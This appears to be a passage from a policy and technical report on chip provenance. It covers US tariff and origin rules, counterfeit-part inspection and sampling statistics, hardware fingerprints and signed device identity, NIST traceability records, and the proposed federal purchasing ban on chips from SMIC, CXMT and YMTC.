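This makes the security reasoning hard to follow. The finding concerns American dependence on foreign factories, and a charge on chips that enter the country and leave again does not obviously reduce it. The threat of a broader tariff is more clearly connected to that dependence. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach* describes a deal in which Taiwan offered $250 billion of new direct investment and at least as much in credit guarantees, with tariff relief tied to verified growth in US capacity. The promised investment still has to be turned into factories.

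Under the tariff, where an H200 was made does not affect the duty owed, but the importer must be able to show where the chip is going. The proclamation allows officials to require certificates of use.

### What followed the July deadline

The proclamation required Lutnick to update the President on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026, so that the President could decide whether to change the tariff. The Commerce Department had not published an update by 27 August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The proclamation does not require Lutnick to publish the update, so Trump may have received it privately.

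That month Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* covered a report that the exemption for data centres might end. Lutnick said on 2 September that the administration was working on a "targeted" policy under which companies that produced in the United States would not pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). But no broader chip tariff followed in the autumn. In late November Taiwan's cabinet said Washington had still not announced one, according to the Taiwanese news report *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* from 聯合新聞網. The January tariff and its exemptions therefore appear to still be in place in early December 2026.

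Two other measures could be mistaken for the missing second stage. A Section 232 proclamation of 6 August covers polysilicon and products made from it, including wafers, but it is aimed at the solar industry, according to Mondaq's *A New Floor For Solar* (2026). On 25 November the administration proposed Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies. Chips and servers from all of them except China would be exempt, and Chinese technology exports could be charged up to 10% more. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* gives 11 March 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

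*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the nearly tariff-free import of $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 to the data-centre exemption. The tariff's performance bands must also explain much of this, since a Blackwell server would owe nothing even without the exemption. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would cost about $180 billion a year, twice CCIA's June estimate. CCIA is a trade association that lobbies for large technology companies, and its figure is for a much broader tariff than January's.

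Origin would matter again under a wider tariff. Taiwan says it has secured a duty-free quota and a maximum rate of 15% on imports beyond it. South Korea has a promise of terms no less favourable than those in comparable future deals. According to The Korea Times' opinion article *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026), this promise is less certain than Taiwan's terms. Taiwan's relief also depends on each company's American operations, so two Taiwanese chips could be taxed at different rates if different companies made them.

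### One server, many answers

The example server gets these results:

| Test | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US customs, chip alone | Where the die became a working circuit | Taiwan |
| US customs, whole server | Whether the Mexican work created a new article | Mexico if the factory solders the boards; perhaps Taiwan if it only fits finished trays |
| USMCA | The agreement's own rules for that product | North American or not, whatever the customs test gives |
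| Trade Agreements Act | Substantial transformation | Mexico or Taiwan; federal agencies may buy from either |
| China's notice, chip alone | Location of the wafer plant | Taiwan |
| Ban on named makers | Whether SMIC, CXMT or YMTC made a covered chip inside | No country; one small memory chip could matter |
| Ownership | Who controls each company | United States, Taiwan and South Korea, plus the Mexican factory's owner |
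| Foreign direct product rules | US technology in the chip's production | Under US export law, wherever it is |
| November 2026 export rule | Status and headquarters of the designer | United States |
| Section 232 tariff | Performance and intended use | No country; no duty on a Blackwell server, or on an H200 server for a large US data centre |

Several rows of the table would change if the die came from TSMC's plant in Arizona and still went to Taiwan for packaging. The current US approach and the Chinese notice would probably both treat the chip as American, but under the approach that customs took to Sharp's wafers in 1990, it would be Taiwanese. Even if the chip is American for customs purposes, that does not entitle the seller to print "Made in USA" on the box. The Federal Trade Commission polices that claim and generally requires "all or virtually all" of a product to be American.

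A buyer who receives a form asking for the country of origin should find out which law the form serves. "Taiwan" may be a correct answer for customs, but a contracting officer would still not know whether the board contains a CXMT memory chip. Similarly, a company worried about a blockade of Taiwan would learn little from a certificate listing an Arizona die as American, because the die still goes to Taiwan for packaging.

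Buyers are safer asking suppliers for the designer, the wafer plant, the packaging site, the memory maker, the board factory and the owner of each. A buyer with that list can work out most of the results in the table, and can do so again when a government changes a rule. A single country name isn't enough to do this. Some sellers already give slightly more detail than one country name. For example, an importer of memory modules asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection about marking its cartons "Die Made in Korea; Assembled in China".

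Customs bases its origin rulings on the importer's own description of how and where a chip is made, so a ruling is reliable only if that description is accurate. An officer at the port can check the shipment against the description. 3PEAK's chips, for example, are Taiwanese or Japanese only if the wafers came from the foundries that 3PEAK named.

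## How a chip's history is recorded and checked

Most provenance checks, like customs rulings, start with someone's statement about the chip. Methods of testing that statement range from comparing paperwork, which is easy to forge, to checking cryptographic signatures that only one particular chip should be able to produce. The stronger methods tend to cover narrower claims, so a buyer may need several.

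### Paper and printed codes

A certificate of conformance is a supplier's signed statement that a delivery matches the order. It normally names the part and quantity, and may name the manufacturer and batch. A careful buyer also asks for the certificates each earlier seller received. Chips carry some of the same information on their packages. A lot code identifies the manufacturer's batch, and a date code usually gives the year and week of production, so 2514 would mean the fourteenth week of 2025.

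A buyer can check a chip's markings and paperwork for contradictions. The manufacturer can check whether it made that lot, and a 2019 date code on a chip that went out of production in 2012 exposes a careless fake. But a forger can copy every code from a genuine chip, and a dealer can attach real papers to the wrong parts. The buyer therefore has to trust every company in the supply chain, including some it has never heard of.

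For a board or a server, the main document is the bill of materials. An indentured one shows which part sits inside which, so a reader can see that a memory chip belongs to a particular network card. The 2026 executive order on tracing defence supply chains includes a duty to submit a bill of materials. But a bill of materials usually describes a product's design, and manufacturers often approve several interchangeable memory chips for the same position. It may name Samsung, Micron and CXMT for one position without showing which company's chip is in the server the buyer received. To find out, the buyer needs a factory record of that individual server.

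### Inspection, and what a sample can show

When a part's records are incomplete, buyers can examine the part itself. SAE International, an engineering body, writes standards for the aerospace and car industries. Its *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) covers these examinations and applies once a user decides to accept parts that lack records tracing them to the original manufacturer, come from a broker, or raise other concerns. A companion standard, AS5553, covers purchasing, supplier management and what to do after finding a fake, according to Quality Digest.

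The amount of testing depends on the risk. *SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022), by the chair of the SAE committee responsible for the standard, describes a score that combines the supplier's record, the effect of a failed part on the product and the effect of a failed product on its users. The score puts the part in one of five tiers. According to PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), an accreditor's checklist for assessing laboratories, the laboratory must do at least the moderate-risk tests if the customer supplies no rating.

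For a complex chip at moderate risk, laboratory staff look over every part in the lot and then study a sample more closely. They search for signs that somebody sanded off an old label, measure the package, and use X-rays to see inside it and to identify the metals in the pins. They also run basic electrical tests at room temperature and open some packages to look at the die. The cheap and easy checks generally come first. Staff look for up to 69 listed defects, such as faint traces of an earlier marking or a missing wire between the die and the package.

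A single defect, such as a completely different die or a missing one, can be enough to condemn a part. Other signs are ambiguous, and the laboratory may need further tests to tell a counterfeit from a badly made original. Ideally, it compares the part with an authentic one or with the manufacturer's published limits. If it has neither, it can check whether the parts in the lot are consistent with each other, but this is a poor test when all the parts are the same fake.

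Most of the tests cover only a sample, so a bad part may escape them. Suppose a fraction p of a large lot is counterfeit and the laboratory tests n parts chosen at random. The chance that all of them are good is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one fake is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the parts in a lot are fake, a laboratory that tests 100 of them has a 63.4% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of finding at least one fake, so it would approve the lot more than a third of the time. Testing 300 parts raises the chance of finding one to 95.1% (1 − 0.99^300).

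The formula also assumes a test that never misses a fake. AS6171 sets a target confidence of 65% at moderate risk, which is an average over all the defects relevant to that type of part. If this meant that the tests had a 65% chance of spotting any given fake, the results would be noticeably worse:

| Parts tested | Every fake spotted | 65% of fakes spotted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 48% |
| 300 | 95% | 86% |

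The last column is only a rough guide. A crude fake has several defects, each giving the laboratory another chance to catch it, while skilled counterfeiters leave fewer defects. Azarian's list of what the field still needed in 2022 included unbiased data on how well the tests detect fakes of different quality.

AS6171's sampling plan allows no failures. If the laboratory judges one part suspect, it stops and tells the customer, who can reject the lot or pay for a larger sample. Lots of 200 parts or fewer have their own sampling plan. Small lots are easier to check because a sample of a given size covers more of the lot. If a lot of 200 contains two fakes, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them about 75% of the time.

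None of this arithmetic works if the seller picks the sample, as L-3's supplier did.

A pass means only that the tests performed found no evidence of counterfeiting. The buyer is trusting the laboratory's competence, which is why the standard requires independent accreditation. Inspection is also poorly suited to detecting deliberate sabotage. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), which scores how well a set of tests covers the known defects, excludes tampered devices. Azarian explains that these are difficult to detect because a malicious circuit has to pass the usual factory tests to reach a customer, and the change can be as small as a different concentration of impurities in the silicon.

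His committee was working on a method to recover a chip's netlist (its circuit elements and the connections between them) from the physical device and search the netlist for unwanted behaviour. Recovering a full netlist generally means stripping the chip down layer by layer, which destroys it, so the buyer has to assume that the other chips match the one tested.

### A number for every chip

A lot code can cover thousands of chips. Single-device traceability gives each chip its own number, and SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chipmakers, has a specification for this, T23. Many manufacturers write an identity into tiny fuses on each die when they test the wafer. It typically consists of the lot, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer. After packaging, a laser can mark the outside with a small square code that a camera reads.

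The packaging plant has to link the number inside the chip to the one on the outside of the package. For a Blackwell GPU, that means recording which dies and memory stacks went into each package. Another SEMI standard, E142, defines digital maps of wafers and of the trays and strips that hold packages, so a plant can record where each die came from and where it went.

A buyer can then look up a chip's number in the manufacturer's database and learn when the chip was made, which tests it passed and which customer received it. This can catch a fraud that inspection may miss, in which a factory makes more chips than the designer ordered and sells the extras itself. The extras are the same product and could pass every physical test, but their numbers would be missing from the designer's register, as long as the factory cannot add them.

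Identification numbers can be copied because they aren't secret. A counterfeiter can print the code from one genuine package on a thousand fakes, and each will return a valid record. The manufacturer notices only if enough buyers look up their chips for the same number to appear in several places. A number stored in a chip's fuses is harder to change than a printed label, but someone who builds a fake chip can make it return a copied number. The men accused in the Super Micro smuggling case allegedly used a simpler method, replica servers with serial-number stickers.

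### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, identifies a chip by unintended manufacturing variations that make every transistor slightly different, even on the same wafer. One common design takes the fingerprint from static memory, the fast memory inside most processors. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, usually depending on a slight mismatch between its transistors. The resulting pattern is mostly stable on one chip and differs between chips.

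The manufacturer reads the pattern at the factory and stores it, a step called enrolment. A verifier later reads the same cells and compares the two patterns. Heat, voltage and age flip some of the bits, so the patterns rarely match exactly and the verifier has to accept a few errors.

Suppose that the pattern has 128 bits and the verifier tolerates up to 20 errors. If the bits of a wrong chip behave like independent coin tosses, each of the 2^128 possible patterns is equally likely. The chance of a false match is the share of those patterns that differ from the stored one in 20 places or fewer:

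[C(128,0) + C(128,1) + … + C(128,20)] / 2^128

Here C(128,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 128 bits are wrong. The sum is about 1.46 × 10^23 and 2^128 is about 3.40 × 10^38, so the probability is about 4.3 × 10^−16, or one in 2.3 quadrillion. Even among ten million chips, which form about 50 trillion pairs, the chance that any two would match by accident is only 2%.

Real memory cells are not perfectly random, and the chance of a false match depends heavily on the statistics of the actual chips. If the circuit's layout made two different chips agree on 60% of their bits on average instead of 50%, that chance would still be only about two in a billion, but it would be more than four million times higher than at 50%. The verifier would also wrongly reject about 1.6% of genuine chips if age and temperature gave each of their bits a 10% chance of flipping. Raising the limit on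 mismatched bits would reject fewer genuine chips but accept more impostors.

These figures describe accidents, not deliberate attacks. Someone who steals the enrolment database knows the expected responses. Some PUFs give a different response to each of many inputs, and researchers have trained software on enough examples to predict the responses of several such designs. In 2013 a group in Berlin used a focused ion beam, a tool for editing circuits, to make a second chip whose memory gave the same fingerprint as the first. Each copy requires expensive equipment and time, so this method threatens a few valuable targets more than the general market.

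The buyer must also trust whoever carried out the enrolment, because a match shows only that this is the same chip the factory measured. If the chip already contained a malicious circuit then, it will still match at every later check.

### Signed device identity

Cryptographic signatures avoid the need to store a secret pattern for every chip. Each chip contains a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The manufacturer signs a certificate confirming that this public key belongs to a chip it made.

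To check the chip, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the verifier tests the signature against the chip's certificate. The number is new each time, so a fake can't pass by replaying an old signature. A fake can copy a genuine chip's serial number and certificate, but it can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

Several industry specifications build on this idea. One is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from a consortium called the Trusted Computing Group. When the chip powers on, code that nobody can change combines a secret in the hardware with a hash of the first firmware due to run. A hash is a short number calculated from a whole file, and any change to the file produces a different one. The chip derives its keys from the combined value, so altered firmware leads to keys that the verifier does not recognise.

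The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standardises security messages between parts of a computer. A server can use it to request a graphics card's certificates, have the card sign a random number and obtain a signed list of the firmware the card is running.

A platform certificate covers a whole computer. The company that assembles the computer signs a list of the machine's components and ties the list to the key of a security chip inside, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A buyer can then compare the list with what is in the machine.

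NIST showed that this could work with commercial laptops and servers. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022) describes a project with Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, the disk maker Seagate and the National Security Agency, among others. The manufacturers stored signed descriptions in their devices, and the project team checked that each description came from the right company and matched the device's actual parts. The team started with laptops, then added servers and a monitoring system to help detect swapped components and changed firmware during use.

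This was a laboratory prototype with willing manufacturers. Some of the tools were not commercial products when the guide was published, and Diamond and colleagues tell adopters to expect "gaps and challenges". The method also cannot check equipment that left the factory without a signed description, which includes most older spares of the kind that troubled the Air Force.

The buyer has to trust the manufacturer's signing key and the factory that installed the secrets. A thief with the signing key could issue valid certificates for fakes. An attacker with physical access may also be able to extract a chip's own key. In October 2025, university researchers in the United States reported that they had extracted an attestation key from an up-to-date Intel server processor, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 to tap the wires to its memory. A data centre's owner has physical access to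 every machine, which matters when the owner is under suspicion.

A valid signature is not evidence that a chip is new, because a used GPU still has its key and will pass the signature check even if a dealer sells it as unused.

### Why a valid signature does not name the other chips' makers

Suppose a server contains a genuine Nvidia GPU and a network card with CXMT memory. The verifier sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU signs it correctly. This shows that the reply came from something holding a private key that Nvidia has certified. It does not show who made the network card's memory, because the signature does not depend on that memory.

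Ordinary memory chips usually have no private key, so they can't sign anything. Many can report a manufacturer's code when software requests it, but the code is unsigned and can be copied. Power regulators and other small parts often report nothing.

The platform certificate gets closer, because the server's builder can list the network card and might list its memory. *Network Device Attestation Workflow*, a 2019 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, includes "platform provenance" among the things a device can assert about itself. It also describes attestation as a way to protect the supply chain after manufacturing. But a signature on a list shows only who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. If the builder bought finished network cards from another company, it may know their model and serial numbers without knowing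 who made their memory. The certificate would then be valid but omit the memory's manufacturer, which a purchasing ban depends on.

*How to Validate the Platform Certificate* (2024), by the network equipment maker ZPE Systems, gives customers a similarly limited check. Its steps confirm that ZPE generated the certificate in the device, which helps customers detect a substituted device. To know who made each chip inside, customers still depend on what ZPE recorded and how well it questioned its suppliers.

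Nvidia's certificate for a GPU is good evidence that Nvidia vouches for the chip. Nvidia could add a statement that TSMC made the die in Arizona, and most buyers would believe it, but they would be relying on Nvidia's records and honesty. A signature made afterward cannot show which factory a piece of silicon came from, so somebody has to record that when the chip is made.

### Records that link to each other

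NIST has spent several years developing a common way to keep such records. Its July 2025 draft, *Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), divides a product's history into five kinds of event: make, assemble, ship, receive and employ (put into service). Each record includes an identifier for the item, the organisation responsible, the time of the event and links to earlier records.

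In one example, a chipmaker writes a "make" record for a chip and a "ship" record that links back to it. A manufacturer of industrial equipment receives the chip and writes a record that links to the shipment. It then makes a second component, such as firmware, and writes an "assemble" record that links to both. The operator of a power grid or other critical service receives the finished equipment and puts it to use.

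The operator can follow the links back to the chipmaker. Each link contains the location of the earlier record and a hash of it. The operator retrieves the record, recalculates the hash and compares the two. If anyone has changed even a date in the record since the next company linked to it, the hashes will differ. Each industry can keep its records in its own database, and a company can publish the facts its customers need while keeping its production methods private.

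The hash protects a record only after somebody has written it. A supplier who enters the wrong factory at the start creates a false record that will pass every later check. Pease and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the integrity of each contributor. They also assume that every item has a unique identifier that can be reliably and permanently attached, and they leave the choice of method to each industry. If a counterfeiter copies a genuine chip's printed code onto a fake, the fake will therefore appear to have the genuine chip's whole history. A fingerprint or private key in the chip would make this much harder.

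The draft's five events also handle the cutting of wafers badly. A factory processes a wafer as one object and then cuts it into many dies, so one history has to become many. The draft suggests a "split" record for this but leaves it to future research. It also defers events after a product enters service, including resale, refurbishment and disposal. These are the events that buyers of recycled parts most need to see. Lawfully exported AI chips can also go missing during them, which has led to proposals for location checks on the chips themselves.

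NIST published the final report in September 2026. The abstract of *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, says the report came with open-source software to show how the scheme works. However, NIST's announcement, *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, says the software was still in final review and would be published later. The announcement describes current tracing systems as often fragmented and specific to one sector, and it presents wider adoption as a future benefit. Companies now have a published design, but neither document reports a chipmaker using it to trace production.

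### A manufacturer's own programme

Chip companies have started to sell traceability as a feature. Intel contributed its Transparent Supply Chain tools to NIST's laptop and server project, including software for verifying machines and online storage for their data. It now also promotes an Intel Assured Supply Chain.

The claims for that programme come from promotional material. FedTech's *How Government Can Assure Supply Chain Integrity* (2026) credits it with "a verifiable chain of custody" and a manufacturing route limited to certain countries or regions. The article does not list those places, give audit results or explain how a customer would verify the chain of custody. The claim is plausible because Intel runs many of its own factories and is well placed to know where its wafers have been. A government buyer would still want to know whether the route includes packaging and testing,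 whether the records follow individual chips or whole lots, and whether anyone outside Intel has inspected them.

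## The federal purchasing ban on chips from listed Chinese makers

From 23 December 2027, US federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. Companies that sell to the government will then need to know who made the chips in their products, including cheap chips that nobody has had a reason to trace. The ban is in Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2022. The FAR Council, which issues the Federal Acquisition Regulation, published a draft rule on 17 February 2026 that would write the ban into federal contracts.

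Congress set 23 December 2025 as the deadline for a final rule, according to Mondaq's *(Don't) Let The Chips Fall Where They May* (2024). The council missed that deadline, took comments on its draft until 20 April 2026, and does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The delay does not postpone the ban, because the statute sets its start date. But contractors' exact duties, such as how to check their suppliers and how quickly to report any banned chips they find, depend on the final wording.

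### The telecoms ban that came first

Section 5949 resembles Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, which bans telecoms and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and a few other Chinese companies. Part A of Section 889 stops agencies from buying the equipment. Part B stops them from hiring any company that uses it, even in offices that do no government work. In practice, contractors had to remove the equipment from their whole business, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* (2026).

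In September 2022 Senators Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn proposed adding chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC to both parts of Section 889. Under that proposal, a company could have lost federal work over one CXMT chip in an office printer. Congress instead passed a separate section without the general ban on use, so a contractor may keep CXMT memory in its own office computers. Congress also gave industry five years from passage before the chip ban starts, compared with two for Part B of Section 889, as Mondaq's *Section 5949* points out.

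The newer ban, Section 5949, is stricter than Section 889 in one respect. It applies to any product that includes a covered chip, however small or cheap the chip is, while Section 889 applies to a larger product only if the banned equipment is a substantial or essential component of a system, or critical technology within it.

### Which chips the ban covers

The draft, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips "designed, produced, or provided" by SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, or by their subsidiaries, affiliates or successors, and products and services that use those chips. It applies whatever the customs origin of the chips.

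SMIC's chips are the hardest to identify by brand, because a foundry's chips usually carry the brand of the company that designed them, which may be American or European. CXMT and YMTC design their own memory chips, but another company may build them into a memory module or drive and sell it under its own brand.

The government can add makers to the list without a new act of Congress. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the FBI, find that a company is owned by, controlled by or "otherwise connected to" the government of a country of concern, and publish the finding. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus any that the Commerce Secretary adds. "Otherwise connected to" is a loose test, and state investment is common in China's chip industry, so the list could eventually cover much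 of that industry.

### Two prohibitions

Under the first prohibition, an agency may not buy an electronic product or service that includes a covered chip, whether the product is a laptop for a payroll office or a radar.

The second prohibition bars agencies from buying an electronic product for a critical system if that product uses another electronic product that contains a covered chip. In the council's example, an agency can't buy a drone's ground control station for a critical system if the drone contains a covered chip, even if the station itself contains none.

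Critical systems are mainly those that serve intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, military command or weapons. Officials can add more, but routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems don't count. The council seems to have softened this part since 2024. Its May 2024 advance notice would have applied the second prohibition unless the agency stated otherwise, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Releases Rulemaking On Prohibitions For Semiconductors* (2024). The 2026 draft requires the agency to identify the critical system when it invites offers, which is easier for sellers because they often can't know where a customer will install a control panel.

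### Off-the-shelf goods and very small purchases

Section 5949 does not mention commercial goods. Under general procurement law, such a statute does not apply to them unless the FAR Council decides in writing that it should. The council intends to make that decision for commercial products, including off-the-shelf goods, and a similar one for purchases below the usual threshold for simplified buying.

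The ban also covers micro-purchases, the small purchases (up to $15,000 for most goods) that staff often make with a government payment card. The council included them because agencies buy many electronics that are critical to their work this way. This may be the hardest part to enforce, because an employee who buys a memory stick from a shop is unlikely to get a certificate about its chips, and the shop probably couldn't provide one.

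The ban doesn't cover most commercial services, so an agency doesn't need to ask whether a hotel has CXMT memory in its reservation computers. It does cover IT and telecoms services, so it probably applies to a cloud provider that rents computing power to an agency. The provider could keep using servers it bought before the ban began, but would need to check the chips in newer ones.

### Exceptions and waivers

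The council does not want agencies to remove old equipment. Agencies may keep equipment they have before 23 December 2027 and continue buying spare parts and support for it, even if the parts contain covered chips. An agency could therefore buy a replacement CXMT memory module in 2030 for a server it acquired in 2026.

Commercial products and services with no alternative source get an extra year, until 23 December 2028. If the government lists a maker after signing a contract, that maker's chips remain acceptable under the contract unless both sides amend it to ban them. Electronic services that are only incidental to the work, such as the contractor's own payroll, are also exempt. The government, not the contractor, decides whether an exception applies.

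An agency head can waive the ban for up to two years at a time if no compliant product is available when needed at US market prices, or at a price that isn't prohibitive, and the waiver is unlikely to compromise critical national security interests. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can each grant a waiver to any agency if they find it serves those interests. The secretaries of Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy can do so after consulting one of those two officials.

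The council calls exceptions and waivers a bridge, "not an indefinite reprieve". But an agency head can renew a waiver, and the draft doesn't limit the number of renewals.

### What a contractor would have to do

A contractor would start with a reasonable inquiry before making an offer. It would list the electronics it sells to the government and look for information about who made the chips, in its own files and in outside sources such as manufacturers' websites. The council expects most companies to review their whole product range once rather than repeat the inquiry for every offer.

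If a contractor can't determine whether a product contains chips from a listed maker, it must require its direct suppliers to make the same inquiry and certify the result, and those suppliers must require the same of theirs. Companies don't have to hire outside auditors, and they may rely in good faith on a supplier's certificate unless they find a discrepancy or have another reason to doubt it. The Commerce Department may also host a public list of companies that have certified their products, which contractors could rely on in the same way.

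This is more than contractors have had to do under similar rules. The existing Section 889 inquiry does not require them to pass the duty on to their suppliers (Crowell & Moring, *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table*, 2026).

By submitting an offer, the contractor certifies that it has made the inquiry and will not supply covered chips, apart from any it discloses. A disclosure must include what the contractor knows about the product, the chip's maker, the plants involved, the chip's function and possible substitutes. Agency staff then decide whether an exception applies, whether to seek a waiver or buy from another supplier.

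After winning the work, a contractor that finds a covered chip, or has reason to suspect one, must tell the contracting officer in writing within 72 hours, even if an exception might apply. Section 5949 allowed up to 60 days, but the council chose 72 hours because other security rules have similar deadlines and officials can do more about a problem they learn of early.

Contractors that report are protected from civil liability, and the government can't treat them as unfit for future contracts because of the report. If another company made the product, the contractor only has to report on time. A contractor that made or assembled the product itself must also make a "comprehensive and documentable effort" to find and remove the chips. Even then, the agency can choose a different product.

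The duty to tell private customers is much narrower. It applies only to contractors and subcontractors that design chips with US technology or software and buy from SMIC or a maker the government adds later. Buying from CXMT or YMTC does not trigger it. A typical case would be an American chip designer that uses SMIC as its foundry, which would have to tell non-federal customers which products contain SMIC chips, perhaps on its website or in its sales agreements. If such a company failed to report a covered chip to the government, it would also have to pay for any corrective work.

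### A laptop with one unidentified memory chip

Suppose a reseller offers a civilian agency 200 laptops in January 2028. Each has a solid-state drive with a small memory chip that holds the drive's working data. The laptop brand bought the drives from another company, which buys these chips from Samsung, Micron or CXMT, whichever is cheapest that month.

If the laptop's drive contains a chip from CXMT, the agency can't buy the laptop without an exception or a waiver. The reseller checks its files and the laptop brand's website, but finds only the drive's model, not who made its chips, so it must ask the laptop brand to inquire and certify. The laptop brand then asks the drive maker, the only one of the three companies whose purchase records could show who made the chips.

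The drive maker may find that all these drives have Micron chips. It certifies this to the laptop brand, which certifies to the reseller, and the reseller can make its offer without seeing the drive maker's records.

The drive maker may instead find CXMT chips. The reseller could disclose them and ask for a waiver, but it would probably not get one, because plenty of laptops have no CXMT chips. For the same reason, the extra year for products with no alternative wouldn't help. The simplest solution is to offer the same laptop with a different drive.

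The hardest case is a drive maker that used chips from all three suppliers and kept no record of which chips went into which drives. The draft's certification has no option for "unknown". If the reseller learns that CXMT is one of the suppliers, it has reason to suspect a covered chip and should disclose that or change the drive. But if the drive maker wrongly certifies that its drives comply, and nobody further up the chain has reason to doubt it, the reseller can certify the same laptops in good faith. The government's protection therefore depends heavily on what the drive maker knows and is willing to admit.

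A technician could open a laptop and read the label on the chip, but the draft doesn't require this. If the drive maker mixed its suppliers, checking one laptop wouldn't show who made the chips in the other 199.

If the drive maker admits in June that some drives contained CXMT chips, the reseller has 72 hours to report it. Because the reseller didn't build the laptops, reporting on time protects it from civil liability. For the same protection, the laptop brand would also have to show a serious effort to find and remove the chips. Neither company would have to tell private customers who bought the same model, unless it also designs chips and buys from SMIC.

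### What the government expects it to cost

The council estimates that the rule would cost $1.86 billion over ten years before discounting, or $1.40 billion at a discount rate of 7%. Companies would bear nearly all of the cost. The first year would cost $530 million, including $489 million for companies, and each later year would cost about $150 million.

The companies' first-year costs break down like this:

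| Task | Companies | Average cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | 550,000 | $352 | $194 million |
| Inquiry by prime contractors | 45,900 | $1,118 | $51 million |
| Inquiry by their suppliers | 229,500 | $380 | $87 million |
| Replacing products they resell or use | 2,295 | $50,000 | $115 million |
| Redesigning products they make | 115 | $325,000 | $37 million |
| Disclosures, reports and customer notices | varies | varies | $9 million |

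The council's notice gives $152 million for redesign, but 115 companies at $325,000 each comes to $37 million. The larger number is the sum of the replacement and redesign costs, so it looks like a mistake. With $37 million, the rows add up to about $493 million, close to the council's total.

Some of the assumptions behind the table are weaker. The council admits that it has little information about how many products contain covered chips. It assumes that 5% of the companies that must make an inquiry will find some, and describes this as 5% of prime contractors and subcontractors together. But the figure it uses, 2,295, is 5% of the prime contractors alone. If 5% of both groups had to replace a product, 13,770 companies would do so at a total cost of $689 million, more than the council's whole first-year estimate. Some of that would be double counting, since a supplier and its customer might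 both report the same product.

The inquiry also appears to take little time. The council's paperwork estimate allows 12 hours for a prime contractor to check several products and about four hours for a supplier to check one. That is plausible for a reseller with a few kinds of printer but hard to believe for a company that builds servers with more than a million parts, though an average over 45,900 companies can include some that need far more time.

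The notice describes the ban's benefits, such as fewer chances for an enemy to plant a backdoor and better knowledge of supply chains, but puts no dollar value on them. It gives no example of a backdoor in a chip from any of the three makers.

### What the commenters wanted

Eighteen respondents commented on the council's advance notice in 2024. Some argued that the council should not take the actions it was considering, because electronics supply chains are so complex and covered parts can enter at so many stages of manufacturing. Others asked it not to go beyond what Congress had required, to limit compliance costs and to protect trade secrets. Some wanted contracting officers to decide when the ban would apply, rather than have it in every contract.

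The council conceded an extra year for commercial products that have no alternative, but it refused to exempt commercial products altogether. It also decided against making contractors submit evidence such as a hardware bill of materials, because of the cost and how the industry currently uses such documents. A later rule could add this requirement.

The objection about tracing is partly right, since no reseller can follow every chip back to a factory, but the draft only requires each company to question the one below it. Errors can still accumulate. If a chip's history passes through four suppliers and each gives a correct answer 95% of the time, the chance that all four are correct is about 81%. A broker who mixes stock from several sources may be unable to give a correct answer.

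The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, by contrast, supports the ban, including its coverage of commercial goods and IT services. In its comment on the 2026 draft, it asks the council to make sellers document their search for covered chips, which goes a little further than the draft's certification. In the laptop case, this documentation would let an investigator see whether the reseller had asked about the drive.

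The group also wants more protection for companies than the draft offers. It would shield companies that made a reasonable inquiry into their own products and missed a covered chip, as well as those that found one and reported it. This would be fairer to small manufacturers misled by suppliers, but it could give companies less reason to search carefully unless officials checked the quality of their documented searches. Although the group strongly supports the ban, it recommends concentrating on the products most likely to be compromised to keep costs down.

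### The Part 40 proposal

On 23 June 2026 the council proposed a new version of FAR Part 40, which covers information and supply chain security. Mondaq (2026) describes it as the main place for restrictions now spread across several parts of the FAR. These restrictions include Section 889, the bans on Kaspersky software and TikTok, limits on foreign drones, and orders that exclude particular suppliers for security reasons. The proposal is part of a rewrite of the whole FAR, and comments closed on 23 July.

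The proposal would set one standard of reasonable inquiry for all these bans. A contractor would have to check accessible information it already possesses, but would not have to conduct an audit or gather outside information, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*. Contractors would have 72 hours to report a problem under any of the bans, up from the current one business day under Section 889. The proposal would also clarify that an employee's use of personal equipment, for example, does not by itself count as a contractor's "use" of banned telecoms equipment.

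Section 5949 is not among the bans that Mondaq lists. If the council finalised both drafts as they stand, contractors would face two different inquiry standards in the same part of the FAR. The laptop reseller would only need to check its own information for signs of Huawei equipment, but it would have to ask the laptop brand for a certificate for the memory chip.

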